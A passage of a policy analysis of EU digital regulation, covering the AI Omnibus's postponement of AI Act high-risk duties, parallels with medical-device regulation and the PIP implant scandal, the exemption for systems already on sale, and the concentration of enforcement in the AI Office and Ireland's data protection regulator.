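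The laws overlap only partly. For example, the 2019 regulation normally requires a mid-sized booking site to give a small hotel that depends on it at least 15 days' notice of new terms, and 30 days' notice with reasons before closing its account. The Digital Services Act also requires reasons when a platform suspends an account for breaking its terms, but it sets no such notice periods. The Digital Markets Act does not cover a mid-sized site. To remove only the duplication, legislators would have to repeal the articles that the newer laws cover and keep the notice periods.

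## Postponing the stricter rules

The AI Omnibus kept most high-risk duties but delayed their start. Until those duties apply, only older laws protect people. Something similar happened with EU medical-device law, where two stricter regulations replaced three directives in 2017. In 2026 manufacturers were still lawfully selling devices that nobody had checked against the new rules.

### Breast implants and the 2017 regulations

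In March 2010, French inspectors found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants. A 2012 review for the British government estimated that 15–30% of them ruptured within ten years, compared with 10–14% for other brands. The review found no sign of long-term damage to health, but many women had surgery to remove the implants.

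TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial gel beforehand. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the old directive did not generally oblige notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices.

The two 2017 regulations, on medical devices and diagnostic tests, require manufacturers to provide more clinical evidence. They also require outside checks by notified bodies for many more products. The Commission estimated that the share of diagnostic tests needing an outside check would rise from about 8% to about 80%. Manufacturers could previously approve much diagnostic software themselves, but it now needs an outside check too. Notified bodies must also visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

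### A shortage of notified bodies and five extensions

After the scandal, authorities supervised notified bodies more strictly, and their number fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. The remaining ones had to qualify again under the new regulations, and the British ones left the system with Brexit. Only 20 had qualified when the device regulation began to apply in May 2021, rising to 36 by January 2023 and about 50 by 2025. For diagnostic tests, six had qualified by autumn 2021, seven months before the diagnostics regulation began to apply.

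Legislators responded by moving the deadlines:

| Date of the change | What it postponed | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Low-risk devices that newly needed a notified body, including some software | May 2020 | May 2024 |
| April 2020 | Start of the device regulation, because of the pandemic | May 2020 | May 2021 |
| January 2022 | Diagnostic tests already on sale that newly needed a notified body | May 2022 | May 2025 to May 2027, depending on risk |
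| March 2023 | Devices already on sale | May 2024 | December 2027 or December 2028, depending on risk |
| June 2024 | Diagnostic tests already on sale | May 2025 to May 2027 | December 2027 to December 2029 |

The 2023 extension was the largest. In April 2022, manufacturers held 22,793 valid certificates under the old directives, and 17,095 of these would have expired in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024. New certificates do not always replace old ones one for one, but the gap was plainly too large to close in time.

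Manufacturers shared the blame with the notified bodies, since they had submitted little more than a third as many applications as there were old certificates. The 2023 extension therefore came with conditions. Manufacturers could keep selling an old device only if they applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed a contract with one by September 2024. They also had to follow the new rules on monitoring devices after sale and reporting incidents, and could not significantly change the device's design or purpose.

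Most of the evidence on medical devices being withdrawn comes from the industry. In surveys from around 2022, roughly half of the manufacturers that replied planned to drop products. Paediatric cardiologists warned that makers were withdrawing catheters for newborns with heart defects because the market was too small to cover the cost of a new certificate. Firms also drop products for ordinary commercial reasons, so the surveys cannot show how many were dropped because of the regulation.

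Harm to patients from the delays is even harder to measure. The EU had planned Eudamed, a central database of devices and incidents, for 2020. Four of its six modules became compulsory only in May 2026, and the module for incident reports was not one of them.

In December 2025, four years before the last extension runs out, the Commission proposed easing both regulations. Besides costs and bottlenecks, its reasons included poor coordination and notified bodies that applied the same rules differently, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). The Commission expects to save 3.3 billion euros a year, including 2.4 billion in administrative costs. The proposal would relax the classification of certain devices and end the fixed five-year renewal of certificates, as Trevino explains in the trade-press column *Everyone Is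 Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. It would also tighten the oversight of notified bodies. But if it passes, some of the stricter requirements will disappear before every older device has had to meet them.

### New dates for the AI Act

The AI Omnibus delayed the duties for Annex III uses, such as sorting job applications, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in Annex I products by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Banks, whose credit scoring falls under Annex III, welcomed the extra time, but since August 2026 they have had to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

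The European Union blames the postponement on late standards, slow national authorities and late guidance. These delays were real, but the Commission could have done more to limit them. The 2024 Act lets it write "common specifications", official technical rules that can stand in for standards when the standards bodies miss a deadline. It had not adopted any for high-risk systems when it proposed the postponement. It also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

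The Commission proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready for Annex III uses, and twelve months after for Annex I products. The proposal also set latest possible start dates, which Parliament and the Council turned into the fixed dates now in the law. Firms can plan around a fixed date, and the Commission cannot influence it by withholding its confirmation. However, the duties cannot begin sooner if the standards arrive early.

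### Where the standards stand

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, missed their 2025 deadlines for standards supporting the AI Act. In October 2025 they decided on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip its final vote if the earlier consultation went well. At a meeting that November, the Commission pressed the two bodies for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

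One standard has met that target, on quality management, the internal procedures a firm uses to make sure its systems comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The progress of the others is clearest from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), written in July by Denmark's standards body, and from the German body's notice, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026):

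| Subject of the standard | Stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | Comments closed on 30 July 2026 in Denmark and 11 November in Germany |
| Cybersecurity | Danish comments closed on 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | Danish comments closed on 20 August 2026 |
| Computer vision | Experts were working through the comments in July 2026 |
| Bias | Consultation due to start in September 2026 |
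| Data quality and governance | Consultation due to start in September 2026 |

A fact sheet on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists 18 published AI standards and 35 in development. As of October, however, only the published standard on quality management gave firms a presumption that they comply with the Act.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a finished standard reflects the law before citing it in the Official Journal. The quality-management standard was cited about nine months after its consultation ended in January 2026. At that pace, the risk-management standard would gain legal effect around August 2027, leaving firms less than four months to apply it before the Annex III duties start. The original timetable allowed about 15 months. Skipping the final vote could save some time, but a dispute over the comments could cancel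 out the time saved.

The drafts on bias and data quality were the furthest behind in July. The duty to examine training data also has the fewest counterparts in product law, so firms may get the least help with the part of the Act that is newest to them.

Finishing the standards quickly also has risks. CEN and CENELEC planned to leave some comments for the next version, so the first version may contain weaknesses that experts have already pointed out. Outsiders have trouble judging this because the drafting is largely closed to them. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

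### Systems already on sale

The postponement also increases the number of systems that may never have to meet the duties. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the AI Omnibus, this exemption also covers every later unit of the same type and model if the first unit was on the market before that date. Recitals are not binding, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles.

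Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and its first customer starts using it in November 2027. The firm may sell the same version to hundreds of other employers in 2028, 2030 or later without managing its risks or examining its training data as the Act requires. The exemption also covers the employers, who do not have to assign a trained person to oversee the software. A competitor that launches similar software in January 2028 must meet all the duties.

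Under the 2024 Act, the cut-off was August 2026, so software launched in November 2027 would have had to comply from the start. The delay exempts another 16 months of launches. If firms launched 30 new types a month, that would be 480 types, and any sold unchanged for five years would remain exempt long after the postponement ended.

This is generous by the standards of EU product law, which normally requires each unit to meet the rules in force on the day it goes on sale, whatever the age of the design. The device extensions departed from that principle too, but with tighter limits:

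| | Older medical devices since 2023 | Older high-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Last date for selling the old design | December 2027 or December 2028 | None for most systems |
| Steps needed to keep the exemption | Apply to a notified body and sign a contract by set dates | None |
| Monitoring and incident reports under the new law | Required | Not required |
| What ends the exemption early | A significant change in design or purpose | A significant change in design |

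The AI Act's rules on synthetic content are also stricter. Providers whose image or text generators were on sale before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial. The Act's bans apply to all systems, old or new.

The number of systems that benefit depends on how often they change. Software firms often retrain and update their products, and a recruitment tool that switches to a new language model might well lose its exemption. This limits the harm from the exemption, but it also gives firms a reason not to fix faults. If a firm discovers that its software ranks older applicants too low, correcting the design could subject the software to all the duties at once, while leaving the fault alone would not.

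It is also unclear whether small design changes end the exemption. Recital 39 says that later units are exempt as long as the design "remains unchanged", but then says that a "significant change" ends the exemption. The preamble to the 2024 Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider foresaw when it first assessed the system's compliance. An exempt system may never have had such an assessment. An inspector in 2030 would need to know what the design looked like in November 2027, but the Act did not require the provider to document it.

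Systems intended for public authorities are the main exception. Their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. The AI Omnibus kept that date but postponed the start of the Annex III duties, so the grace period for those systems shrinks from four years to two years and eight months. The exception protects people whose benefits or school places depend on an older system, but not people who are refused a loan by a private bank using software of the same age.

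### What the delay buys and what it costs

The best argument for postponement is that a rule protects nobody if no one can check compliance. In the device case, if the May 2024 deadline had held, hospitals would have lost thousands of products because of a queue, whether or not anything was wrong with them. Without a standard, two AI providers could reach very different views of what "suitable accuracy" requires, and in a country without a working authority, nobody would correct either of them.

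The comparison with devices is limited because most Annex III systems do not need a notified body. Their providers check their own compliance. The main exceptions are certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, when the provider cannot rely on a complete set of standards. A shortage of notified bodies would therefore have held up few Annex III products in August 2026. Several duties also make sense without a standard, including keeping logs, putting a trained person in charge of oversight and reporting serious incidents. Legislators could have started those on time and postponed the rest.

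A legal duty can help a victim in court even if no authority enforces it. Under the EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. This helps people who are injured or lose property, but the directive does not cover discrimination, which is the more likely harm from a recruitment tool.

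People also have less protection during this delay than patients had when the medical device rules were postponed. A device on an extended certificate had usually passed a notified body's check under the old directive. Lifts and toys that use AI must still meet their own product laws. Data protection and equality law cover job applicants, but neither requires the checks on training data and accuracy that the AI Act will require.

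It is harder to establish whether one postponement leads to another. The device deadlines moved five times. The EU postponed its law against products linked to deforestation by a year in 2024 and by another in 2025, and the sustainability omnibus postponed the due-diligence law and then cut it back. But the device regulation's own start date moved only once, during the pandemic. Laws that start on schedule also attract less attention, so repeated delays look more typical than they are.

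There is still a plausible reason to expect another delay. Firms that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that waited lost nothing. More firms may wait next time, and their lack of preparation then becomes an argument for postponing the rules again. In 2023, legislators tried to break this cycle for medical devices by requiring manufacturers to apply by a set date. The AI Omnibus has no equivalent, and under recital 39 a firm benefits from launching just before the deadline.

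Critics on opposite sides doubt that the extra time will settle anything. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk duties excessive and argues that the EU has postponed them without fixing them. Civil-society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both sides have a reason to reopen the debate over the duties before they take effect, whether to cut them or defend them.

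There is time for a second postponement. If it took as long to adopt as the AI Omnibus did, the Commission would have to propose it by about April 2027, before most of the standards are likely to have legal effect. If it were adopted as quickly as the sustainability postponement, the Commission could wait until October.

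## Moving supervision to fewer authorities

The EU can merge the authorities that enforce its technology laws separately from merging the laws themselves. The Machinery Regulation gives the EU one set of rules but leaves enforcement to each member state. The AI Omnibus merged the supervisors of AI inside the largest online platforms without changing the duties that apply to it. Merging supervisors, like merging rules, can raise or lower protection.

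### How many enforcers there are

Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that hold 597 mandates under them. Kai Zenner advises a member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen is an independent analyst. One of their examples is TikTok's recommender system, which must comply with the Digital Services Act, the GDPR, the EU's audiovisual media law and the AI Act, each with its own supervisors and timetable.

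The list of laws comes from *A Dataset of EU Legal and Policy Instruments for the Digital World* (Zenner, Marcus and Sekut, 2025). It is broad, covering twelve fields and including a 1987 directive on radio frequencies, the common rules on value-added tax and several funding programmes. It contains proposed and planned laws as well as those in force, and Zenner, Marcus and Sekut do not claim that it is complete. The dataset also lists EU-level bodies, from agencies and advisory boards to standards organisations, but it leaves out national authorities, which do most of the enforcing.

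In a shorter article, *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) write that 315 bodies enforce the 171 laws, but this figure both overstates and understates the number of enforcers. Their longer paper explains that the 597 mandates also cover governance and implementation. The Commission holds about a third of these mandates, but only 18 of its mandates are for enforcement, and they cover 12 of the 171 laws. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness counted differently and found 270 regulators active in digital networks, including national ones.

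These counts do not measure how often two authorities pursue the same firm over the same conduct, the duplication that merging supervisors would remove. They also do not show that the laws contradict each other. *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that digital laws rarely impose requirements that a firm cannot meet at the same time.

### One law and one lead authority: the GDPR

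The GDPR is the best test of merging EU rules and concentrating their enforcement. In May 2018 it replaced the national data protection laws that member states had written under a 1995 directive, and it allowed much larger fines. Under the old law, the British regulator could fine Facebook at most 500,000 pounds that year. The GDPR's maximum is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

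For cases that cross borders, the GDPR makes one national authority the lead, namely the one in the country where the firm has its main EU establishment. The procedure has three stages:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. Those authorities can raise reasoned objections.
3. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision.

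The other authorities can therefore correct a weak decision, but they have much less influence over a case that the lead authority never finishes.

Many large American technology firms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead regulator. It issued €652m in fines in 2024 (Irish Examiner, *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*), and it publishes its own figures in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

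| Irish regulator | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases, including requests for advice | 11,091 | 16,160 |
| Cases concluded | 10,510 | 11,734 |
| Cross-border complaints concluded | 145 | 208 |
| Fines imposed | 652 million euros | 531 million euros |

The regulator had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of 29 million euros. It attributes part of its growing workload to complainants who use AI, which makes their submissions longer and more complex. It had 87 formal inquiries open, 53 of them cross-border, and issued ten final decisions during the year. At that rate, it would take almost nine years to finish the open inquiries. The rate may improve, because the regulator sent out 92 provisional decisions in 2025.

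In 2025, the Irish regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros for sending European users' data to China without guaranteeing equivalent protection there. This was 46% of all fines imposed that year by data protection authorities across Europe, which totaled 1.15 billion euros according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*. TikTok has appealed. The regulator has imposed 4.04 billion euros in fines since 2018, but an Irish court must confirm each fine before the regulator can collect it. In 2025, it collected 125,000 euros, from a Dublin education authority.

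Authorities elsewhere issue many more fines. In 2024 the German authorities issued 416, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each. Zenner and Koomen also repeat a claim by the privacy group noyb that the Irish regulator disposes of 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. That figure dates from April 2021 and is a poor guide to the present. According to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, the regulator received 315 valid cross-border complaints in 2025 and reported 163 amicable resolutions to its European counterparts. An amicable resolution may satisfy the person who complained, but it does not establish whether the firm broke the law or protect its other users.

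The lead-authority system does not explain all the delay. In October 2019 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It completed its inquiry reports in March 2021 but did not send the health service a draft decision until December 2025. The case was purely Irish, so no foreign authority had to agree. The regulator would probably have been slow with Google or Meta under any procedure that relied on the same staff.

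In 2025 the EU adopted additional rules for cross-border GDPR cases, which apply from April 2027. They set common criteria for admitting complaints and give the lead authority 12 to 15 months to investigate, with an extension of up to a year for the most complex cases. Zenner and Koomen warn that cases may still drag on if authorities face no consequences for missing the deadlines. The rules do not cover domestic cases like the one in Tullamore.

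Having a lead authority limits other national regulators' power to act on their own. In 2023, the Italian regulator issued an emergency order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy for about a month. Any national regulator could act because OpenAI had no EU establishment then, and so no lead authority. Once a firm has a base in Ireland, the Irish regulator normally has to move first.

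On balance, the GDPR raised protection on paper everywhere and made very large fines possible. But enforcement against the biggest firms came to depend on a few offices, one of which had too few staff for its caseload.

### What the AI Office now supervises alone

The 2024 AI Act already let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The AI Omnibus makes this power exclusive and extends it to cases where two companies in the same group developed the model and the system. The office also has exclusive power over AI in very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

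| AI system | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that a company builds on its own model | AI Office |
| AI feature inside a very large platform | AI Office |
| Recruitment tool that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authority |
| Medical device with AI built on the maker's own model | National authority |
| Safety software for a power grid, built on the maker's own model | National authority |

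The exceptions also include certain systems that banks, police forces and border agencies provide themselves, and AI for the administration of justice. Outside firms that use a system stay under national supervision. Suppose a model developer sells its own recruitment tool to an employer in Lisbon. The AI Office would check whether the developer examined the training data, and a Portuguese authority would check whether the employer put a trained person in charge. If the tool rejects too many older applicants, each authority may find only part of the cause.

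The office's powers resemble the Commission's in competition cases. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it. If inspectors need a court's permission, the national judge may check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary.

A company under investigation can offer commitments. If the office makes them binding, it closes the case but can reopen it if the company breaks them or gave misleading information. This may fix a problem sooner than a legal fight would. However, the office then never rules on whether the company broke the law, which leaves other firms and possible victims without a precedent.

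The office can otherwise find a breach and impose the AI Act's fines. It can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including some that the Act's general list of fines leaves out. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that, for example, refuses an inspection. For a company with a turnover of 36.5 billion euros a year, the maximum is 5 million euros a day. On paper, enforcement against these companies has become stricter.

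### Where the single office has gaps

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The AI Omnibus makes these steps the "first point of entry", in the words of its preamble, for assessing the platforms' AI. The AI Office keeps its power to investigate afterwards.

This arrangement spares a platform from analysing the same risk twice. But it puts the platform's own assessment first, and a limit on sharing evidence weakens the review that follows. Under the preamble, officials may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the Commission's platform team finds internal test results showing that a chatbot encourages self-harm, the AI Office may be unable to use them without the company's consent and would have to request them again.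 Moving both laws to the Commission was supposed to make supervision coherent, but the two teams do not work from a shared set of evidence. Zenner and Koomen report that the teams have already struggled to coordinate on deepfakes.

*Enforcement spotlight* (2026), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), finds that the Digital Services Act covers harms from AI on platforms but misses standalone chatbots. Addressing harms from those chatbots therefore depends on the AI Act's own rules.

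A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can no longer open a case itself. It can send the office a reasoned request, and the office has four months to say that it intends to act or explain why not. The law sets no deadline for the investigation that follows. National authorities also have no equivalent of the GDPR's reasoned objection, so they cannot force a vote on a decision they consider too weak. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant details to the authority in the provider's home country.

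The same office is responsible for outside checks before sale, which some biometric systems need. For systems within its remit, the Commission appoints notified bodies to act on its behalf. If the office misunderstood how a type of face-recognition system fails, it could miss the fault both before and after sale. The calculated benefit of a second check would then be close to zero.

### A longer route for rights bodies

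Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documents that the Act requires. Under the 2024 text, they could ask for these directly. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which gets the documents from the provider or user if it does not have them. For a system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, an equality body would presumably have to ask the AI Office in Brussels.

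The change has some advantages for rights bodies. They can now request information as well as documents, and the new text drops a phrase that tied this right to the high-risk uses in Annex III. A small equality body may also obtain more with a regulator's help than on its own. However, the amended Act requires the authority to act "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. If national law gives a rejected job applicant six months to bring a discrimination claim, a slow answer could use up most of that time. Rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly, so the effect will vary between countries.

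### How many people the AI Office has

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, and in 2025 it put the number at more than 125. Many of them work on research funding, innovation and policy. The AI Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" for enforcement, subject to the EU's budget procedure, but gives no figure. It lets the office recover the cost of its work from companies it finds in breach.

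Other supervisors give an idea of the staff needed. According to Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), written by the economist Mario Mariniello, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) expects to have slightly more than 400 staff, about half of them directly supervising 40 financial groups. Using a ratio of ten staff for each supervised company, Zenner and Koomen estimate that overseeing general-purpose models and related data processing would need 140 people for 10 to 14 companies, more than the whole AI Office had in 2025. They also cite a 76% staffing shortfall in the Commission's supervision of the Digital Markets Act.

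### One strong enforcer or several weaker ones

The best argument for a single enforcer is that few people can examine an advanced AI system. Most member states lack the expertise to supervise the AI Act, according to Zenner and Koomen, and 27 authorities competing for the same engineers would each end up with too few. Larger agencies also appear to do better work in general. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 countries in which larger agencies had a better reputation for quality. Bigger countries tend to have agencies that are both larger and more experienced, though, so size may explain only part of the difference.

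A central office also stops firms from escaping strict supervision by choosing a lenient home country. The Commission has shown that it can act against large firms. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) lists fines of 500 million euros for Apple and 200 million for Meta under the Digital Markets Act, and 19 enforcement actions under the Digital Services Act between May and the autumn of 2025.

The main argument against moving supervision to fewer authorities is that nobody can step in when the only enforcer fails. It may fail because it has too few staff, as in Ireland, or because it has reasons to hold back. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based. In 2025, it delayed its decisions against Apple and Meta after American tariff threats. In early 2026, according to Zenner and Koomen, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally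 directed the delay of a fine against Google that the competition department had already prepared. More than thirty civil-society groups called this a capitulation.

These cases concern other digital laws, and the Commission did eventually fine Apple and Meta. Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had wrongly applied the laws it enforces, but noted that a failure to open a case is hard to detect. It also warned of the opposite danger, that the Commission could favour European firms by punishing foreign ones too harshly.

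### The proposal for an independent agency

In September 2026 Zenner and Koomen proposed taking enforcement away from the Commission in stages, a plan covered in Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026). In 2027 the existing EU-level bodies would form a forum, without binding powers, to share information and write joint guidance. During the 2028–2034 budget period, the EU would then turn the agency that now runs health and digital funding programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency of 450 to 500 staff. Treaty changes would come last.

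The agency would enforce the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models against the largest companies. It could take over a cross-border GDPR case if the Commission formally found that national enforcement had failed. The Commission would still decide which companies the laws cover, but an independent board would investigate and impose fines. Fees from the companies would pay for part of the agency's work, so governments could not easily leave it short of money.

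Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why an independent agency could protect the EU against trade threats. Suppose that enforcing a rule against an American firm is worth 2 billion euros to the EU, and that a trade war would cost each side 5 billion. If Washington convincingly threatens tariffs, the Commission can expect to lose 3 billion by enforcing the rule and nothing by holding back, so it holds back. An agency that looks only at the evidence would enforce the rule anyway. Tariffs would then cost the United States 5 billion without changing the agency's decision, so Washington would have little reason to impose them.

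In the model, threats can only be aimed at the enforcer. But Washington could instead press Parliament and the Council to weaken the law, or press the Commission over which companies to designate. Formal independence may also do little to help. Bruegel cites research that found no benefit where governments kept some control in practice, and in January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain over an investigation by Ofcom, its independent communications regulator.

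EU case law also limits how much discretion agencies can have. Since the Meroni judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has not allowed them wide political discretion, though in 2014 it accepted that they may use some judgement within precise conditions. Deciding whether a company has reduced a "systemic risk" enough may require more judgement than that. Barczentewicz, in *The Digital Omnibus Won’t Work Without Enforcement Reform*, objects to independent enforcers for a related reason, arguing that the data protection authorities already widen the law through formally non-binding guidance that nobody can effectively challenge in court.

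Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act, because AI rules are still changing and the Commission would lose the experts it needs to revise them. Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant parts of the AI Act will have applied for two years by the next budget period. That is true for general-purpose models but not for high-risk systems, because the AI Omnibus postponed the duties that apply to them.

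An agency would also remain a single enforcer, and it could still be slow, as the Irish regulator is despite being independent by law. A cheaper safeguard would be to let a national authority act by itself if the AI Office refused its request or missed the four-month deadline. The AI Omnibus has no such provision. The Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency. At the time of the first evaluation, the duties for Annex III systems will have applied for only eight months, and those for AI in products will just be starting.

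## What could be merged next, including the rules for the most powerful models

The AI Omnibus was the first stage of a longer plan. On 19 November 2025, the day it proposed the omnibus, the Commission also opened a review of all EU digital law. Companies have used that review to ask for further cuts to the AI Act, including to its rules for the most capable AI models. Those rules are harder to merge than the rules for lifts or machines, because much of what they require appears in no other EU law.

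### What the Digital Fitness Check examines

The Commission wants the Digital Fitness Check to establish how its digital rules interact, what they cost firms in total, and how well they support competitiveness, EU values and fundamental rights. *Digital egnethetskontroll*, a page on the Norwegian EU-law tracker Europalov, reproduces this description. The total cost is the newest element, since an impact assessment normally covers one law. If five laws each take a small firm ten hours a month, no single assessment will show the total of fifty.

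Pliauškaitė writes in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, that the omnibuses made targeted technical changes, while the check tests whether the whole rulebook is coherent and still relevant. The consultation closed on 11 March 2026, and the check was still under way in early December. The AI Omnibus had been in force for four months by then, so the check's findings could not inform it.

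They may also come late for the next round. In its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, the European Commission promises to address "regulatory simplification opportunities" in transport, housing and digital policy. It also plans a pact against gold-plating, the practice of adding national requirements to EU law. Governments would have to be open about their additions, and a "review and remove" procedure would deal with those that burden firms. A country can use such additions to protect its residents after the EU lowers a minimum standard, as Germany or Denmark could do for factories.

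The Commission published its yearly reports on simplification the same day. Five omnibuses, including the AI one, were in force at least in part, and negotiators had reached political agreement on three more, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, intends to continue a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*.

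Thirteen member states led by Austria called for a "deep cleaning" of EU law in September, according to Euronews' *13 EU countries call for 'deep cleaning' of European laws* (2026). They want a systematic review of how new rules would affect businesses, and an "implementation and consolidation year" to clean up existing ones. Most digital laws need the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states in the Council. The 13 states therefore cannot pass a law alone, but they can block one by voting together, because only 14 others would remain.

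Another commissioner, Michael McGrath, told a privacy conference in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

### What companies want to remove

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology firms, sent the Commission 18 recommendations, the best of which concern duplicate work. Its *Response to the European Commission’s Digital Fitness Check Consultation* (2026) points out that one automated system can require a data protection assessment under the GDPR, a fundamental rights assessment under the AI Act, and reports under a 2024 directive on platform work such as food delivery. The three use different methods to cover much the same risks. The association wants a thorough GDPR assessment to satisfy the other two laws wherever the risks are equivalent,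 an approach it calls "assess once, comply many".

The duplication is narrower than this suggests, because the AI Act requires its assessment mainly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private delivery company that assigns orders to riders would not normally need one. The Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk. The Commission could design the template to reuse answers from a GDPR assessment without changing any law.

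The association's plan for cyber incidents would change the duties themselves. The association says the current "triple clock" of 24, 72 and 96 hours makes security teams watch deadlines when they should be fighting the attack. It proposes a single 72-hour deadline for NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act, counted from the moment a firm confirms the incident. That is stricter than the 96 hours the Commission has proposed for the GDPR, but it would abolish the 24-hour first warning under NIS2 and the much faster notice that banks must give under DORA. A firm that became aware of a serious break-in on Monday and finished confirming it on Wednesday would report by Saturday instead of Tuesday, leaving other firms that run the same software without a warning for four more days.

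CCIA Europe also wants to merge the EU's 2021 law on terrorist content into the Digital Services Act. It would repeal the provisions it considers redundant and keep the older law's aims, such as the removal of flagged content within an hour. But the merger would leave a gap for smaller services, such as a small file-sharing site. The 2021 law can require any hosting service that terrorists use to take special measures, while the risk assessments in the Digital Services Act apply only to the very largest platforms.

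Meta (2026) goes further, asking the Commission to halt new digital laws, including the Digital Fairness Act, until it has reviewed and reformed the existing ones, and to give every digital regulator a binding duty to promote innovation and growth. As evidence of harm, it cites its own AI assistant, which it says reached the EU nearly 18 months late and with fewer features, and a 2026 review of research on the GDPR that called the evidence on innovation "overwhelmingly" negative.

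Neither example shows that duplicate rules were to blame. Meta says that an exercise limited to finding overlaps "will not address the main problems", and it wants a substantive review of the GDPR. This admission helps separate the case for removing duplicates from the case for having fewer duties. Bitkom, a German industry association, also wants the review to go beyond the omnibus, though the examples in its *Digital Fitness Check of the European Commission* are mostly overlaps between laws. In *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*, the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv welcomed the 2027 programme for singling out digital law.

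### The economists' objection to many vetoes

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026), a US research centre, warns that overlapping data laws create an "anti-commons", an idea from property law in which a resource goes underused because too many parties can block its use. In the 1990s, for example, many Moscow shops stood empty while traders sold from kiosks outside, because several agencies could each block the use of a shop. ICLE sees a similar risk where the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act both govern the same data.

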